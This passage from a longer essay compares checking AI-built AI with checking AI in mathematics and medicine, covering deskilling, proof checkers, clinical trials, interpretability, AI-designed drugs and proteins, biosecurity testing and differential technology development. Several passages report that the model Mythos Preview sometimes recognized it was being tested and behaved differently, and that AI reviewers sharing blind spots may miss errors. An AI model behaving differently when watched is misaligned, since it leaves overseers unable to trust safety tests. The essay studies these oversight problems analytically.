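Later results are more reassuring. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period with AI. The experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimeters in 28.3 percent of examinations before they had AI and in 27.2 percent after they lost it. Their odds of finding one were 7 percent lower afterward, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 24 percent lower to 12 percent higher. In the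 Polish study, the odds of finding an adenoma fell by 31 percent after adjustment for differences between patients, a larger drop than any in that interval. However, the two studies counted different growths, and the Polish doctors kept switching between days with and without AI. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025), a three-year study at a single center, found no decline in detection during examinations without AI.

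*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in medical diagnosis, concludes that the evidence of harm comes from single studies or weak designs and doesn't establish how large or lasting the effect is. Longer reliance may have a larger effect. *Scientific American* describes a group of accountants who had used a non-AI automated system for over a decade. By the time they lost it, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks.

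AI researchers who delegate experiments could lose skill faster than the Polish and Norwegian colonoscopy doctors. The doctors still held the instrument and watched the screen throughout, whereas a researcher may see only the final report. But the loss may matter less in AI research, because a doctor may have to work without AI on some days, while a researcher might never need to. Forgetting how to write a particular kind of program does little harm if agents write it well.

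AI researchers must be able to notice when an agent is wrong, and the medical evidence on this ability is more worrying. Sánchez describes experiments in which doctors' accuracy fell sharply when the AI's suggestions were incorrect, and another in which wrong advice misled even doctors trained in how AI works. In one randomized trial, doctors with access to GPT-4 scored 76 percent on diagnostic cases and doctors without it scored 74 percent, while GPT-4 alone scored 92 percent. Putting a person in charge of a strong AI system therefore doesn't guarantee that the pair will do as well as the system alone.

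None of these studies examined AI researchers. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) notes that, more generally, experiments can measure what people learn but are small, while companies' usage data cover millions of people but don't record what they learn. An AI company could fill part of this gap by planting known mistakes in its agents' work and counting how many its staff find. Repeating the test each year would show whether staff were getting worse at finding mistakes.

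### Checks that stand outside the AI

AI can also exceed human understanding in mathematics and medicine. Some people argue that the problem is worse in AI R&D because mathematicians and doctors have something other than AI to fall back on.

Mathematics has the best outside check because computers can verify proofs. In 2012, for example, Georges Gonthier and colleagues finished a computer-checked proof of the Feit–Thompson theorem, a result about symmetry whose original proof filled about 250 journal pages.

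A proof checker is a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules of logic, so people can know that a theorem is true without reading its proof. The part that applies the rules can be small enough for people to examine, and it works the same way whether a person or an AI system wrote the proof. Proof checkers therefore make it possible to verify more proofs than people could read, but they don't help anyone understand why the theorems are true.

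People still have to confirm that the computer has checked the right statement. Fortunately, a theorem's statement is usually far shorter than its proof. OpenAI's September 2026 proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, shows that speeds can become infinite when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. A computer can confirm that statement, but only someone who knows the subject can explain why it matters that the proof needs an outside force.

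Medicine relies on what happens to patients. Sánchez describes the Swedish MASAI trial, which randomly assigned about 106,000 women to standard breast screening or screening with AI support. Radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without it. The researchers then counted the cancers that appeared between screenings, which might have included tumors that doctors missed because of the AI. They found 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it. The researchers could make this comparison without understanding how the AI recognized tumors, and the AI had no influence over which women later fell ill.

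An outside check is useful only if someone carries it out. Sánchez also describes an AI model that hospitals were already using to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Routine use had not revealed how poorly the model performed, but when researchers tested it independently, it scored 0.63 on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

When the product is another AI system, engineers have good outside checks on some of its abilities. They can time a program to see whether it runs faster, or test a model on problems with known answers that were not in its training data. They have no equivalent check for safety. A proof checker can't verify the statement "this model will not deceive its users", because nobody has a precise definition of deception that covers every conversation. Computer-checked proofs could still help with simpler parts of the system,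 for instance by showing that a program controlling agents' access to files meets its specification.

Companies therefore test how a model behaves in a sample of situations. Unlike a drug in a clinical trial, a model may recognize that it is being tested and behave differently, as Mythos Preview sometimes did. The tests may also depend on AI. At Anthropic, Claude writes most of the code, reviews every change and judges whether coding sessions succeeded. If the copies of Claude doing these jobs share a blind spot, the reviewer may miss the writer's mistake and the judge may count the result as a success.

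| | Computer-checked proof | Clinical trial | Safety tests of a new AI model |
|---|---|---|---|
| What settles the result | Fixed rules of logic | Patients' health | Scores from programs, people and other AI models |
| Can the thing under test react to being tested? | No | No, though patients and doctors can | Yes |
| How long the result stays valid | Permanently | As long as the treatment and patients stay similar | Often only until the next version |
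| What people still have to judge | Whether the statement is the right one | Whether rare or slow effects matter | Whether the tests resemble real use |

Some checks on AI safety remain. Staff can inspect the work themselves, and a company can invite outside testers. It can also check a newer model with an older one that it has examined thoroughly, though the older model may be too weak to spot subtle problems. Real use eventually exposes many faults, but by then the model may have caused harm or passed the faults to a successor.

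Without human understanding, safety is therefore harder to check in AI R&D than in mathematics or medicine, but speed and test scores are not. A company can confirm that each new model is more capable without understanding how it works, and can keep going on that basis, but it has no equally good way to confirm that the model is safe.

### Looking inside the network

Interpretability research tries to work out what a neural network is doing by examining its internal activity. It is the most direct way to address the problem of AI systems that people cannot understand, and a 2026 result suggests that networks may be easier to interpret than many researchers had thought.

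A network consists of many small units called neurons, each of which is more or less active depending on the text. Researchers have generally thought that a typical neuron responds to several unrelated concepts, so labeling neurons one by one would be hopeless. They therefore trained a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to separate the mixed activity into cleaner "features". *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that this step may be unnecessary, because tracing a model's behavior to individual neurons gave as compact an explanation as tracing it to features.

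If this holds for the largest models, researchers can study a network's own parts without trusting a second network's description of them. But knowing what each neuron does doesn't explain what they do together, just as a list of every employee's job doesn't explain a company's decisions. The number of neurons also becomes a problem again. In an invented example, if 900,000 of a model's million neurons had a clear job, reading their labels at ten seconds each would take 2,500 hours, more than a year of full-time work, and the next model would need new labels. In practice, AI systems would have to do much of the labeling and searching.

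Interpretability has an advantage over other tests because it doesn't rely on what a model writes. Signs that Mythos Preview had recognized a test appeared far more often in its internal activity than in its words. Partial knowledge of a network can be enough to catch a problem like that, but it can't yet show that there are no others.

### Explanations and shared understanding

AI systems can also explain their work, and Shen and Tamkin's trial gives some evidence that this helps people understand it. The programmers who asked for explanations did fairly well on the quiz. Those who let the AI write the code and then questioned it until they understood the result had the highest average, 86 percent, though there were only two of them. Readers can also easily test an explanation of code by running the code and seeing whether it behaves as described.

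Explanations of a model's own thinking are harder to trust. Anthropic (2026) reported that Claude can describe and reason with only a small set of its internal representations, while a much larger amount of processing happens automatically. Claude could therefore honestly explain why it chose an experiment and still leave out most of what led to the choice. Explanations also take time to read, so they help people keep up with the volume of work only if people can safely read them instead of the work itself.

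Another reply is that engineers have long relied on systems no single person understands. Nobody knows every part of an airliner or a large operating system, and managers of research groups don't read all of their staff's code. If that has been acceptable, it is unclear why AI-written work should be held to a higher standard.

But in an airliner, the understanding is spread across many people. One person knows the engines, another knows the landing gear, and when a part fails, investigators can find someone who knows how it was meant to work. An AI company could manage the same way if at least one person understood each important part of the system, even if no one understood the whole. The danger is that agents write, review and maintain some part of the training system for so long that nobody at the company could find a fault in it without asking the agents.

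## What AI aimed at medicine and science delivers

Clinical trials make medical AI easier to check than AI that builds AI, but they also delay its benefits. In August 2026, Transformer reported that no drug labeled as AI-discovered had reached the market, although more than $70 billion had gone into AI for the life sciences between 2020 and 2024. The strongest results so far come from the early stages of drug development, before any patient takes the drug.

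### A drug for scarred lungs

In September 2026, Insilico Medicine (2026) announced that it had dosed the first patient in a Phase III trial of rentosertib, a pill for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis. Phase III trials are the large, late-stage trials that regulators usually rely on to decide whether to approve a drug, and the company says this is the first for a drug developed with generative AI. The disease scars the lungs, and half of patients die within about two to four years of diagnosis. Existing drugs can slow the scarring but don't reverse it.

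Insilico Medicine used one AI system to pick a protein called TNIK as the drug target and another to design a molecule that blocks it. *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* reports that getting from the target to a candidate for formal safety studies took about 18 months. Insilico says this early work usually takes 2.5 to 4 years.

The best evidence that the drug works comes from an earlier trial with 71 patients in China. Researchers randomly assigned them to a placebo or one of three dosing schedules for 12 weeks and measured how much air they could force out after a deep breath. Patients who took 60 milligrams once a day gained 98.4 milliliters on average, while those on the placebo lost 20.3. But each group had only about 18 patients, and the trial's main purpose was to test safety, so the difference could partly be chance. The Phase III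 trial, with 320 patients over 52 weeks, is meant to test whether the benefit is real.

### Proteins designed in a day or two

AI companies have also had their general-purpose models design binders, small proteins that stick to a chosen target in the body and can be a starting point for a drug. In November 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* described models that do this with reasoning and ordinary code. According to *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026), a report on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, GPT-6.2 designed the three-dimensional shapes, specialized models supplied the amino acid sequences and helped choose candidates, and a partner company tested 322 designs. Of these, 35 (10.9 percent) bound to their targets. The original paper on RFdiffusion, a specialized design model, reported 19 percent.

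Results varied widely between targets. oaoage's *OpenAI、GPT-6 でタンパク質の設計。結合を試した35件が狙いの標的に結合* (2026), a Japanese summary, lists 18 successes against one of the five targets but only 1 against another. GPT-6 did much better at modifying existing molecules. When OpenAI had it redesign the binding loops of small antibodies, 128 of 182 versions bound.

Anthropic had reported a higher success rate in August. *Autonomous de novo protein binder design with Claude* (Shanehsazzadeh, 2026) describes campaigns of 24 to 48 hours in which Claude models researched each target, installed and ran public design programs, and delivered 30 ranked designs per target. Two outside laboratories made and tested the designs. Of the 1,320 designs with usable measurements, 354 (27 percent) bound, and 14 of the 15 targets had at least one design that bound. In a recent open competition for one of these targets, 9 of 245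 designs bound. For the same target, 28 of Claude's 90 designs bound, and the best bound more than ten times as tightly as the competition's winner.

OpenAI's and Anthropic's rates aren't directly comparable, since the targets and tests differed and Claude relied on specialized programs to generate the shapes. People also helped Claude a lot by writing a 16,000-word guide to running such a campaign. Still, people made none of the design decisions, and they weren't needed for work that takes experts days of switching between programs.

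To be a medicine, a protein that binds to its target must also avoid binding to other proteins, survive in the body, have the intended effect and do no harm. Neither company has shown this for its designs. Shanehsazzadeh notes that nobody has determined the actual structure of any of Claude's designs, so even the way they attach to their targets is a prediction.

### Trials, data and manufacturing

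More drug candidates help only if someone can test them. In *AI After Drug Development*, Mahajan says that drug developers rarely lack interesting ideas but find it enormously expensive to test each one in people. Mahajan works at Noetik, a start-up that uses AI to predict which cancer patients will respond to a drug. About 95 percent of cancer drugs fail, and Mahajan would consider a 70 percent failure rate a success. At that rate, 30 out of 100 drugs would succeed instead of 5, so a company would need to test three or four drugs for each one that works, compared with 20 today.

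That prediction requires patient data, which are hard to get. A trial team may have thrown its tissue samples away, or kept them but measured only one or two things in them. Companies also don't like to share their data.

AlphaFold, the Google DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins, avoided this problem. It could learn from a large public database of measured proteins, and scientists already had ways to check its answers. *A new golden age of discovery* (Griffin, Wallace and colleagues, 2024), a Google DeepMind essay, says the company looks for problems with plenty of data, a clear measure of success and a huge number of possible solutions. Cancer fits these criteria poorly. Transformer points out that it is more than 200 diseases and that there is no database equivalent to the one for proteins. Measuring what is inside a tumor cell kills the cell, so researchers can't watch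 the same cell evolve.

AI can help with manufacturing too. OpenAI connected GPT-5 to a robotic laboratory to find a cheaper way of making proteins without living cells. The model designed a batch of experiments, the robots ran them, and the model used the results to design the next batch. After six rounds, the cost of making one test protein was about 40 percent below a published benchmark. The model could plan each round quickly, but the reactions still had to be run in the lab, and Scientific American reports that the work took two months and more than 36,000 different reaction mixtures.

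Energy research has even longer waits. Griffin and colleagues describe ITER, an experimental fusion reactor. Its construction began in 2013, and its plasma experiments will not start before the mid-2030s. AI has learned to control plasma in a simulated reactor, which should help researchers make better use of the experiments once they begin. Griffin and colleagues expect that in most fields simulations will guide physical experiments, not replace them.

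### Three years of thinking in a ten-year project

In the United States, a new drug takes roughly 10 to 15 years from the discovery of a target to approval, according to OpenAI figures in Axios' *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research* (2026). Suppose that a drug takes ten years. Three of them go into thinking, which includes reading, choosing a target, designing molecules and analyzing results. The other seven go into experiments, trials and setting up production. If AI makes the thinking s times as fast, the project takes

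years = 7 + 3/s

The drug arrives after 7.3 years if thinking is ten times as fast, and after 7 if thinking is infinitely fast. This is Amdahl's law again, because the work with laboratories and patients doesn't speed up. The split between three years of thinking and seven years of other work is invented, but Insilico's figures fit it fairly well. Cutting early discovery from 2.5–4 years to 12–18 months saves one to three years.

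The best-known case for expecting much more is *Machines of Loving Grace*, in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicts that powerful AI could deliver the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology within 5 to 10 years. He uses "powerful AI" to mean something like a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", with millions of copies of a system better than Nobel Prize winners in most fields.

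Amodei considers a century of progress in one year very unlikely because work with cells, animals and patients takes time. But a few discoveries, perhaps one a year, may account for more than half of all progress in biology. Most of these are tools, such as the gene-editing method CRISPR. Scientists had known since the 1980s about CRISPR, which bacteria use to defend themselves, but they took about 25 years to turn it into a general editing tool. Amodei takes this as evidence that a lack of ingenuity often delayed such discoveries, and that many more talented researchers could make them ten times as often. Many of the discoveries don't depend on each other, so AI systems could pursue them at the same time.

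The formula above leaves this out because it measures how long one drug takes, not how many arrive. If AI produced ten times as many good candidates and trials had room for them, patients would get ten times as many drugs, each after 7.3 years. But trials have limited room. In Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark says today's institutions have "very, very narrow pipes" for new drug candidates.

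Amodei also thinks that the seven years could shrink. Many trials are slow because the drugs barely work, so researchers need large numbers of patients to detect any benefit. As a rule, the number needed falls with the square of the effect:

patients needed ∝ 1 ÷ (size of effect)²

A drug that works twice as well needs about a quarter as many patients in a clinical trial to show that it works. Regulators approved the mRNA vaccines against COVID-19 in nine months, and Amodei believes a very effective drug could get through the whole process in about a year.

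Ruxandra Teslo, a scientist quoted by Transformer, replies that a better drug doesn't shorten the time it takes to prove that patients survive for five years. A vaccine trial during a pandemic finishes quickly because many people catch the disease within months. Cancer trials could finish sooner if researchers had an early sign, such as a change in the blood, that reliably predicted survival. AI might find such signs, but it would have to learn them from trials that take as long as today's. Better drugs would therefore make trials smaller before they made them much shorter, at least for diseases that progress slowly.

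### Whether to build better AI first

If powerful AI would transform medicine, companies could argue that the quickest way to cure disease is to work on AI first and medicine later. According to Transformer, the race to build self-improving AI rests on a similar assumption, that only superintelligence can solve a problem as hard as cancer. Clark also talks about steering the technology into cancer research after AI can build itself, and estimates a more than 60 percent chance that an AI system will fully train its successor by the end of 2028.

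This can be called the detour argument, and its arithmetic looks good at first. Suppose that a company has ten years. It can use today's AI for medicine throughout, or spend two years only on better AI and the remaining eight on medicine. If the later AI does k times as much medical work per year, the detour pays off when

8k > 10, or k > 1.25

At the current rate of AI progress, a 25 percent improvement in two years is very easy to achieve. A five-year detour would still need only an improvement of more than 100 percent (k > 2).

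But k is the gain in all medical work, and better AI may speed up only the thinking. If waiting two years makes the thinking s times as fast, the ten-year project takes 2 + 7 + 3/s years, including the wait. The drug arrives earlier only if s is above 3. The table shows several plans for the same drug.

| Plan | Years until the drug is ready |
|---|---|
| Start now with today's AI | 10 |
| Wait two years, then think ten times as fast | 9.3 |
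| Wait two years, then think infinitely fast | 9 |
| Wait three years, then think infinitely fast | 10 |
| Start the physical work now, add thinking ten times as fast after two years | 7.3 |

A detour of three years or more can never save time in this example, however good the AI becomes. The last plan does best because the slow physical work continues while AI improves. It assumes that two years of physical work can come before most of the thinking, which is realistic for collecting patient data or building laboratories but not for testing a molecule that nobody has designed yet. So even someone who expects AI to improve very quickly has good reason to fund data collection and laboratories now.

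The detour's success depends mainly on whether better AI can also shorten the seven years. If it cuts them by a third, the drug arrives after about 7 years, including the two-year wait. If Amodei is right that a very good drug could take about a year, it arrives in a little over 3 years. In mathematics, computers can check proofs and there are no cells to grow, so thinking is nearly all of the work and the threshold stays close to 1.25. The detour argument is therefore strong for mathematics and much weaker for slow diseases.

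The calculation also leaves out the safety risks of the detour. Emma Pierson, a professor of AI at Berkeley, carries a mutation that gives her roughly a one in four chance of breast cancer, but she wrote that she "will wait a little longer for a cure" if that allows a more careful approach to AI. People who are ill now may also not live to benefit from a cure that comes after the detour, even if it leads to more cures for later patients.

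### Language models and scientific models

The detour argument also assumes that progress in AI is progress in the kind of AI that medicine needs. Du disputes this in *The Scientist and the Simulator*, distinguishing "scientists", language models that read papers, form hypotheses and plan experiments, from "simulators", models that learn from measurements how a physical system behaves. AlphaFold and GraphCast are both simulators. GraphCast, which makes a ten-day weather forecast in under a minute, learned from decades of weather data and uses a different kind of network from ChatGPT.

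Biology needs simulators more than most fields because its details don't average out. A physicist can predict how a gas behaves from its temperature and pressure without following each molecule. A human cell contains about 10 billion protein molecules of many kinds, and an interaction between a few of them may decide whether the cell becomes cancerous. No theory tells researchers which details they can ignore, and the data that could help them find out are slow to collect, noisy and often secret. More than 90 percent of drugs that work in mice fail in people. If Du is right, language models could become excellent scientists after two more years of progress while medicine's simulators hardly improve.

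The protein results of 2026 partly support Du. Claude got its results by running specialized design and prediction programs, as Du's division of labor would suggest. GPT-6.2 also needed specialized models to supply sequences and pick candidates, and OpenAI's general models were weak at predicting a protein's whole structure from its sequence.

But general models are starting to do work that simulators were built for. In a computer test of designing proteins around a fixed piece of structure, 43.7 percent of the designs from OpenAI's latest internal model met the criteria, compared with 27.8 percent for RFdiffusion. Some of that performance may come from memorization, since OpenAI warns that its models could have seen parts of the benchmarks in training. Still, Du's distinction now looks weaker for single molecules, though it remains convincing for whole cells and patients, where neither kind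 of model has enough data. Du also accepts that language models could help people build simulators faster.

A related problem is that language models have improved fastest where a program can score their attempts within seconds or minutes, as in coding. The podcaster Dwarkesh points out in *What I've been thinking about this weekend* that big scientific ideas can take centuries to check. Ancient astronomers rejected the idea that the Earth circles the Sun because they couldn't see the yearly shift in the stars that it implied, and nobody measured that shift until 1838. Drug designs can be checked faster, but a company still can't train a model on thousands of attempts per day if each attempt ends in a five-year trial.

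### What can go wrong outside AI development

The same knowledge of biology can help someone make a weapon. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release with the company's biological content filters switched off. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* says the model beat every model tested before it on three of four knowledge benchmarks relevant to misuse and was excellent at designing proteins. The results don't show what a member of the public could get from the model with the filters on.

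Companies have responded by restricting their models. Axios' *AI turns to health care for an image fix* reports that Anthropic put strict safeguards on Claude Fable 5 after concluding that it could give a bad actor "significant uplift". The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders* notes that the company kept its protein-design work off its most capable model. These safeguards protect the public but can get in the way of honest biologists. They also cover only part of the process, because the design programs that Claude used are open to anyone and Anthropic has published its instructions for running them.

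Moving AI from AI R&D to medicine would not remove this danger and might increase it, since companies would train their models on more biology. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei lists misuse for destruction among the main risks of the same powerful AI that he hoped, in the earlier essay, would cure diseases. Among the dangers of outward use, this one comes closest in scale to those of AI R&D. Like a published model, a disease that spreads from person to person can't be recalled. But this danger requires a person with bad intentions and a working laboratory, whereas a training fault can pass to a model's successor by accident.

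Ordinary errors are more common and easier to contain. In rentosertib's Phase IIa trial, side effects were about as common with the drug as with the placebo, but *A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline* mentions rare cases of liver damage, diarrhea and low potassium. Researchers looked for such problems because a new drug has to go through trials whether a person or an AI system designed it. AI that advises doctors often doesn't go through comparable tests, which is how a poor sepsis model could remain in use in hospitals. By Du's figures, 66 percent of physicians use AI in the clinic.

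Even rare errors add up to many cases when the public uses an AI system. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 million people each ask a chatbot one health question a week and that one answer in 100,000 does serious harm. The chatbot would seriously harm 1,000 people a week, but a test in which 320 users each asked one question would have only about a 0.3 percent chance of producing even one harmful answer.

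Most people may also use a weaker version of a model than the one that gets the most press. For the August 2026 update of GPT-5.6, OpenAI ran its safety tests, including those on mental health, at the models' lowest reasoning settings because these account for the vast majority of use, but it measured dangerous abilities at the highest setting. It also included tests for users under 18 for the first time. A company can correct a public model after it learns of a problem, but that doesn't help the people the model has already hurt.

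### Competition for compute

Five cloud companies own more than 70 percent of the world's AI compute, according to Dwarkesh, and they reserve much of it for OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. As models improve, each hour of compute can do more valuable work, so its price may rise. Dwarkesh worries that this could price out uses other than building more AI, but presents it as an open question. Axios expects a "fraught debate" within two or three years over whether medical research is worth vast amounts of computing capacity.

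The protein campaigns suggest that some medical research can easily compete. Anthropic gave Claude a budget of $10,000 for a campaign against one target and $50,000 for a campaign against 14. The single-target campaign cost about as much as a day and a half of agent use by one of OpenAI's most active researchers. The comparison is rough because the budgets covered rented chips for the design programs but not the cost of running Claude. Even if the true cost were several times higher, a large AI company could pay for hundreds of campaigns without much effect on its other work.

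Companies also have commercial reasons to invest in medicine. Nvidia and the drug company Eli Lilly are building a $1 billion laboratory together, and Isomorphic Labs, Google's drug-discovery spinoff, recently raised $2.1 billion. Axios describes health care as a way for AI companies to find new revenue and improve their image while communities are fighting data centers. Amodei has publicly conceded that AI companies, including Anthropic, haven't yet delivered on their big promises to benefit the world.

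Some hopes for medicine would require far more compute. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has suggested that AI might work out how to cure cancer with 10 gigawatts of compute, about a third of the power that Transformer estimates AI data centers use worldwide. No results so far show that this much compute would lead to a cure. Simulators of cells or patients might eventually need it, but there isn't yet enough data for them to use it well. For the next few years, a company that gave up a large share of its AI R&D compute to help patients would probably do more good by paying for trials and data collection than by running medical models on the same chips.

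## Differential acceleration

An AI system that designs proteins can help people make medicines or weapons, so safety depends partly on which comes first. Differential acceleration means speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones, instead of speeding up or slowing everything. For AI, this means favoring uses that speed up protective technologies more than dangerous ones. Many medical uses of AI don't do this, but some uses of AI to build AI might.

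### Origins of the principle

Sandberg's *Differential Technology Development* gives an early example of the idea from ancient China, where the followers of Mo Zi taught cities how to withstand sieges, hoping to make wars of conquest impractical. The modern version comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002), a survey of ways humanity could come to ruin. Bostrom thought it was probably impossible to stop a technology with large commercial potential, especially if it needed no rare materials or large factories. But he thought people could still change how fast different technologies arrived, and perhaps in what order.

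Bostrom therefore proposed "differential technological development", which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the danger from other technologies. In biology, that would mean promoting vaccines, antiviral drugs, protective gear and sensors while delaying biological weapons for as long as possible. He considered advances neutral for security if they help attackers and defenders equally.

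In *Differential technology development* (2022), Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues turned the idea into advice for governments, research funders and companies. They distinguish protective technologies by how they work. A safety technology changes the dangerous technology itself, like the electronic locks that prevent unauthorized use of nuclear weapons. A defensive technology, such as a vaccine, reduces the harm without changing the source of the danger. A substitute, such as solar power in place of coal, provides the same benefit with less risk. The journal version, *Risk-sensitive innovation* (2024), renames the approach.

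Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, turned this idea into a political program in *My techno-optimism* (2023). Buterin is enthusiastic about technology in general but fears that superintelligent AI could destroy humanity or permanently disempower it. The program is called "d/acc", short for "decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration" (Buterin, *d/acc*, 2025). The words "decentralized" and "democratic" add a condition that Bostrom didn't impose. Bostrom's list of technologies worth promoting included surveillance, because it makes rules easier to enforce, but surveillance can also concentrate power.

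Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) applies the principle to AI. It recommends speeding up the development of AI tools that help people foresee problems, reach agreements or counter a particular danger. Examples include forecasting systems, automated treaty verification, screening for dangerous viruses and automated alignment research.

All these proposals assume that the order in which technologies arrive matters and that people can change it. They also assume that people can tell protective technologies from dangerous ones in advance, and that work on the protective ones doesn't speed up the dangerous ones just as much.

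### Why the order matters

Suppose, with invented figures, that a danger needs five years of thinking work. Its remedy needs four years of thinking and three years of physical work, such as trials and manufacturing. The danger arrives after five years and the remedy after seven, which leaves people without protection for two years. If AI makes the thinking for the remedy a times as fast and the thinking for the danger b times as fast, then

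unprotected gap = (4/a + 3) − 5/b

| What gets faster | Danger arrives after | Remedy arrives after | Unprotected gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5 years | 7 years | 2 years |
| All thinking, five times | 1 year | 3.8 years | 2.8 years |
| Only the remedy's thinking, five times | 5 years | 3.8 years | None, as the remedy is 1.2 years early |
| The remedy's thinking five times, the danger's 1.5 times | 3.3 years | 3.8 years | 0.5 years |

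If all thinking becomes s times as fast, the gap is 3 − 1/s years. It grows as s increases and approaches three years, the time the remedy's physical work takes.

The result depends on the remedy needing less thinking than the danger. If the remedy needed six years of thinking, the gap would be 3 + 1/s years, and speeding everything up would shorten it from four years to a little over three. Getting it below three would require starting the physical work early. If people had already finished two of the three physical years when all thinking became five times as fast, the gap in the original example would be 0.8 years instead of 2.8.

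Biology resembles this example. GovAI points out that AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus copies itself and spreads unaided, while people have to manufacture vaccines, distribute them and give them to one person at a time. Software needs much less physical work. If the remedy's seven years were spent entirely on thinking, making everything five times as fast would cut the two-year gap to less than five months. In practice, defenders would probably gain less, because organizations can be slow to install available fixes.

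Alignment research is also mostly thinking and computing, so a general speed-up would shorten the time between a dangerous AI system and the methods for making it safe. But a shorter gap doesn't necessarily reduce the risk that a fault passes to a successor, because that risk builds up with each generation of models, not with each year. If research moves five times as fast, a company can build as many new models in the shorter gap as it would have built in the longer one.

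The order in which technologies arrive can matter a lot. Sandberg sees no strong reason why vaccines had to come after long sea voyages. If they had come first, they could have prevented the epidemics that devastated the Americas. Encryption is a current example. Fully developed quantum computers could break nearly all the encryption now in use, so the US National Security Agency, Google and others are working on replacements before such computers exist.

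The order matters less if people can survive the wait for a remedy. The ozone layer is recovering because countries agreed to protect it, although they acted only after the damage had begun. The argument for getting the order right is strongest for dangers that might not leave time for a remedy, such as an engineered pandemic or an AI system beyond human control.

### Whether anyone can change the order

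Sandberg describes Bostrom's conjecture that people will eventually obtain every important capability that technology can provide, unless research effectively stops. If that is true, a ban can only delay these capabilities. Sandberg surveyed past bans and found that some worked fairly well, but none was completely effective. A 1995 agreement banned blinding laser weapons before anyone had used them in battle. American limits on the export of encryption in the 1990s largely failed because code is easy to copy.

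Bans tend to work when a technology needs large, visible facilities, when few people want it, and when one authority can enforce the rules. Training a leading AI model takes data centers that are hard to hide, but many companies and governments badly want the technology, and no single authority can enforce rules on all of them.

Speeding up a protective technology requires less agreement. Suppose that 20 organizations could each build something harmful, and each has a 5 percent chance of wrongly deciding that it is safe. The chance that at least one goes ahead is

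1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 0.64

or 64 percent. But if 20 funders each have only a 5 percent chance of backing a useful vaccine project, the chance that it finds at least one backer is also 64 percent. The same arithmetic that undermines bans helps anyone who wants to accelerate something good. Forethought's *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) add that slowing a technology sets people against those who want it, whereas nearly everyone is happy to see useful tools arrive sooner.

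Solar power shows that deliberate support can speed up a technology. Sandberg notes that the price of solar panels fell by about 20 percent each time the total number shipped doubled. At that rate, a panel costs about 11 percent of its original price after ten doublings. Early panels were too expensive to compete, so the technology depended on people who wanted a substitute for fossil fuels. The Manhattan Project and the Apollo program also sped up their technologies, probably by a decade or more, but each used a noticeable share of a superpower's budget.

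Most protective AI tools won't get that kind of money. Forethought thinks people might bring an obviously profitable application forward by only weeks or months, because companies are already working on it. For neglected applications, the gain could be many months or even years. Ways to speed up these applications include collecting specialized data, creating tests that developers can aim for, building software around existing models and persuading companies to devote compute to the work.

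Such gains may not last, because the market may catch up or a new generation of AI may make the work obsolete, as deep learning did with earlier translation software. Forethought answers that a brief lead can still be valuable if it comes at the right time. When AI is improving quickly, a lead of a few months can mean that a protective ability arrives before the danger it guards against, rather than after.

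Economists have studied steering with a different goal. *Steering Technological Progress* (Korinek and Stiglitz, 2026) considers how to guide innovation to raise demand for workers and create better-paying jobs. In the paper's model, how good an innovation is for workers depends on how well it complements their labor, how much the affected workers earn compared with others, and how large a part labor plays in producing the goods involved.

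They find that steering brings larger benefits where social safety nets work less well. As technology makes labor less valuable, the benefits first grow, then decline past a certain point, and redistributing income becomes the better policy. Steering also focuses less on making workers productive and more on improving people's lives. That seems to support directing AI toward goods such as medicine, whatever the effect on wages.

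The model is theoretical and concerns incomes, not catastrophes, so it is only indirect evidence that anyone could develop a remedy before a danger arrives. It also assumes that people direct technological progress, which AI R&D automation could change. In slides for a 2022 talk, Korinek and Stiglitz described this progress as driven by human decisions "for now, at least". If AI agents chose research priorities, people could steer progress only through the objectives they set and the compute they allowed.

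Automation might also make research easier to steer. A company can move thousands of AI agents to a different problem immediately, while a chemist would need time to retrain as a vaccine specialist. Forethought expects decisions about compute to have a growing influence on which applications advance fastest. That would give a small number of people much more power over the direction of research.

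Some critics distrust anyone who would have the power to steer technology. According to a reader's summary, the forum essay *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* argues that such people have motives other than improving the world. GovAI describes how a government could use badly designed rules to slow research at every company except a favored one. This is a better argument against giving one authority control over research than against funding vaccines or secure software, since a funder can't prevent others from working on something else.

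### Telling protection from danger in advance

Inventors and officials have often misjudged new technologies. Hiram Maxim, who invented the machine gun, said it would make war impossible. In the 1960s, Soviet officials told Pyotr Ufimtsev that his work on surfaces that don't reflect radar had no significant military value, and censors let him publish it. American engineers translated his book and used it in designing the stealth bomber.

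Sandberg thinks prediction is easier when the danger comes from a technology's defining feature. Long before anyone built a nuclear weapon, people could tell it would be more destructive than ordinary bombs, because nuclear reactions release so much more energy than chemical ones. Gradual improvement also helps, since people can study an early version and work out what a stronger one would do. Language models that write convincing text, for example, were bound to be useful for scams. Sandbrink and colleagues similarly conclude that foreseeing a technology's effects and changing its timing are both "sometimes viable".

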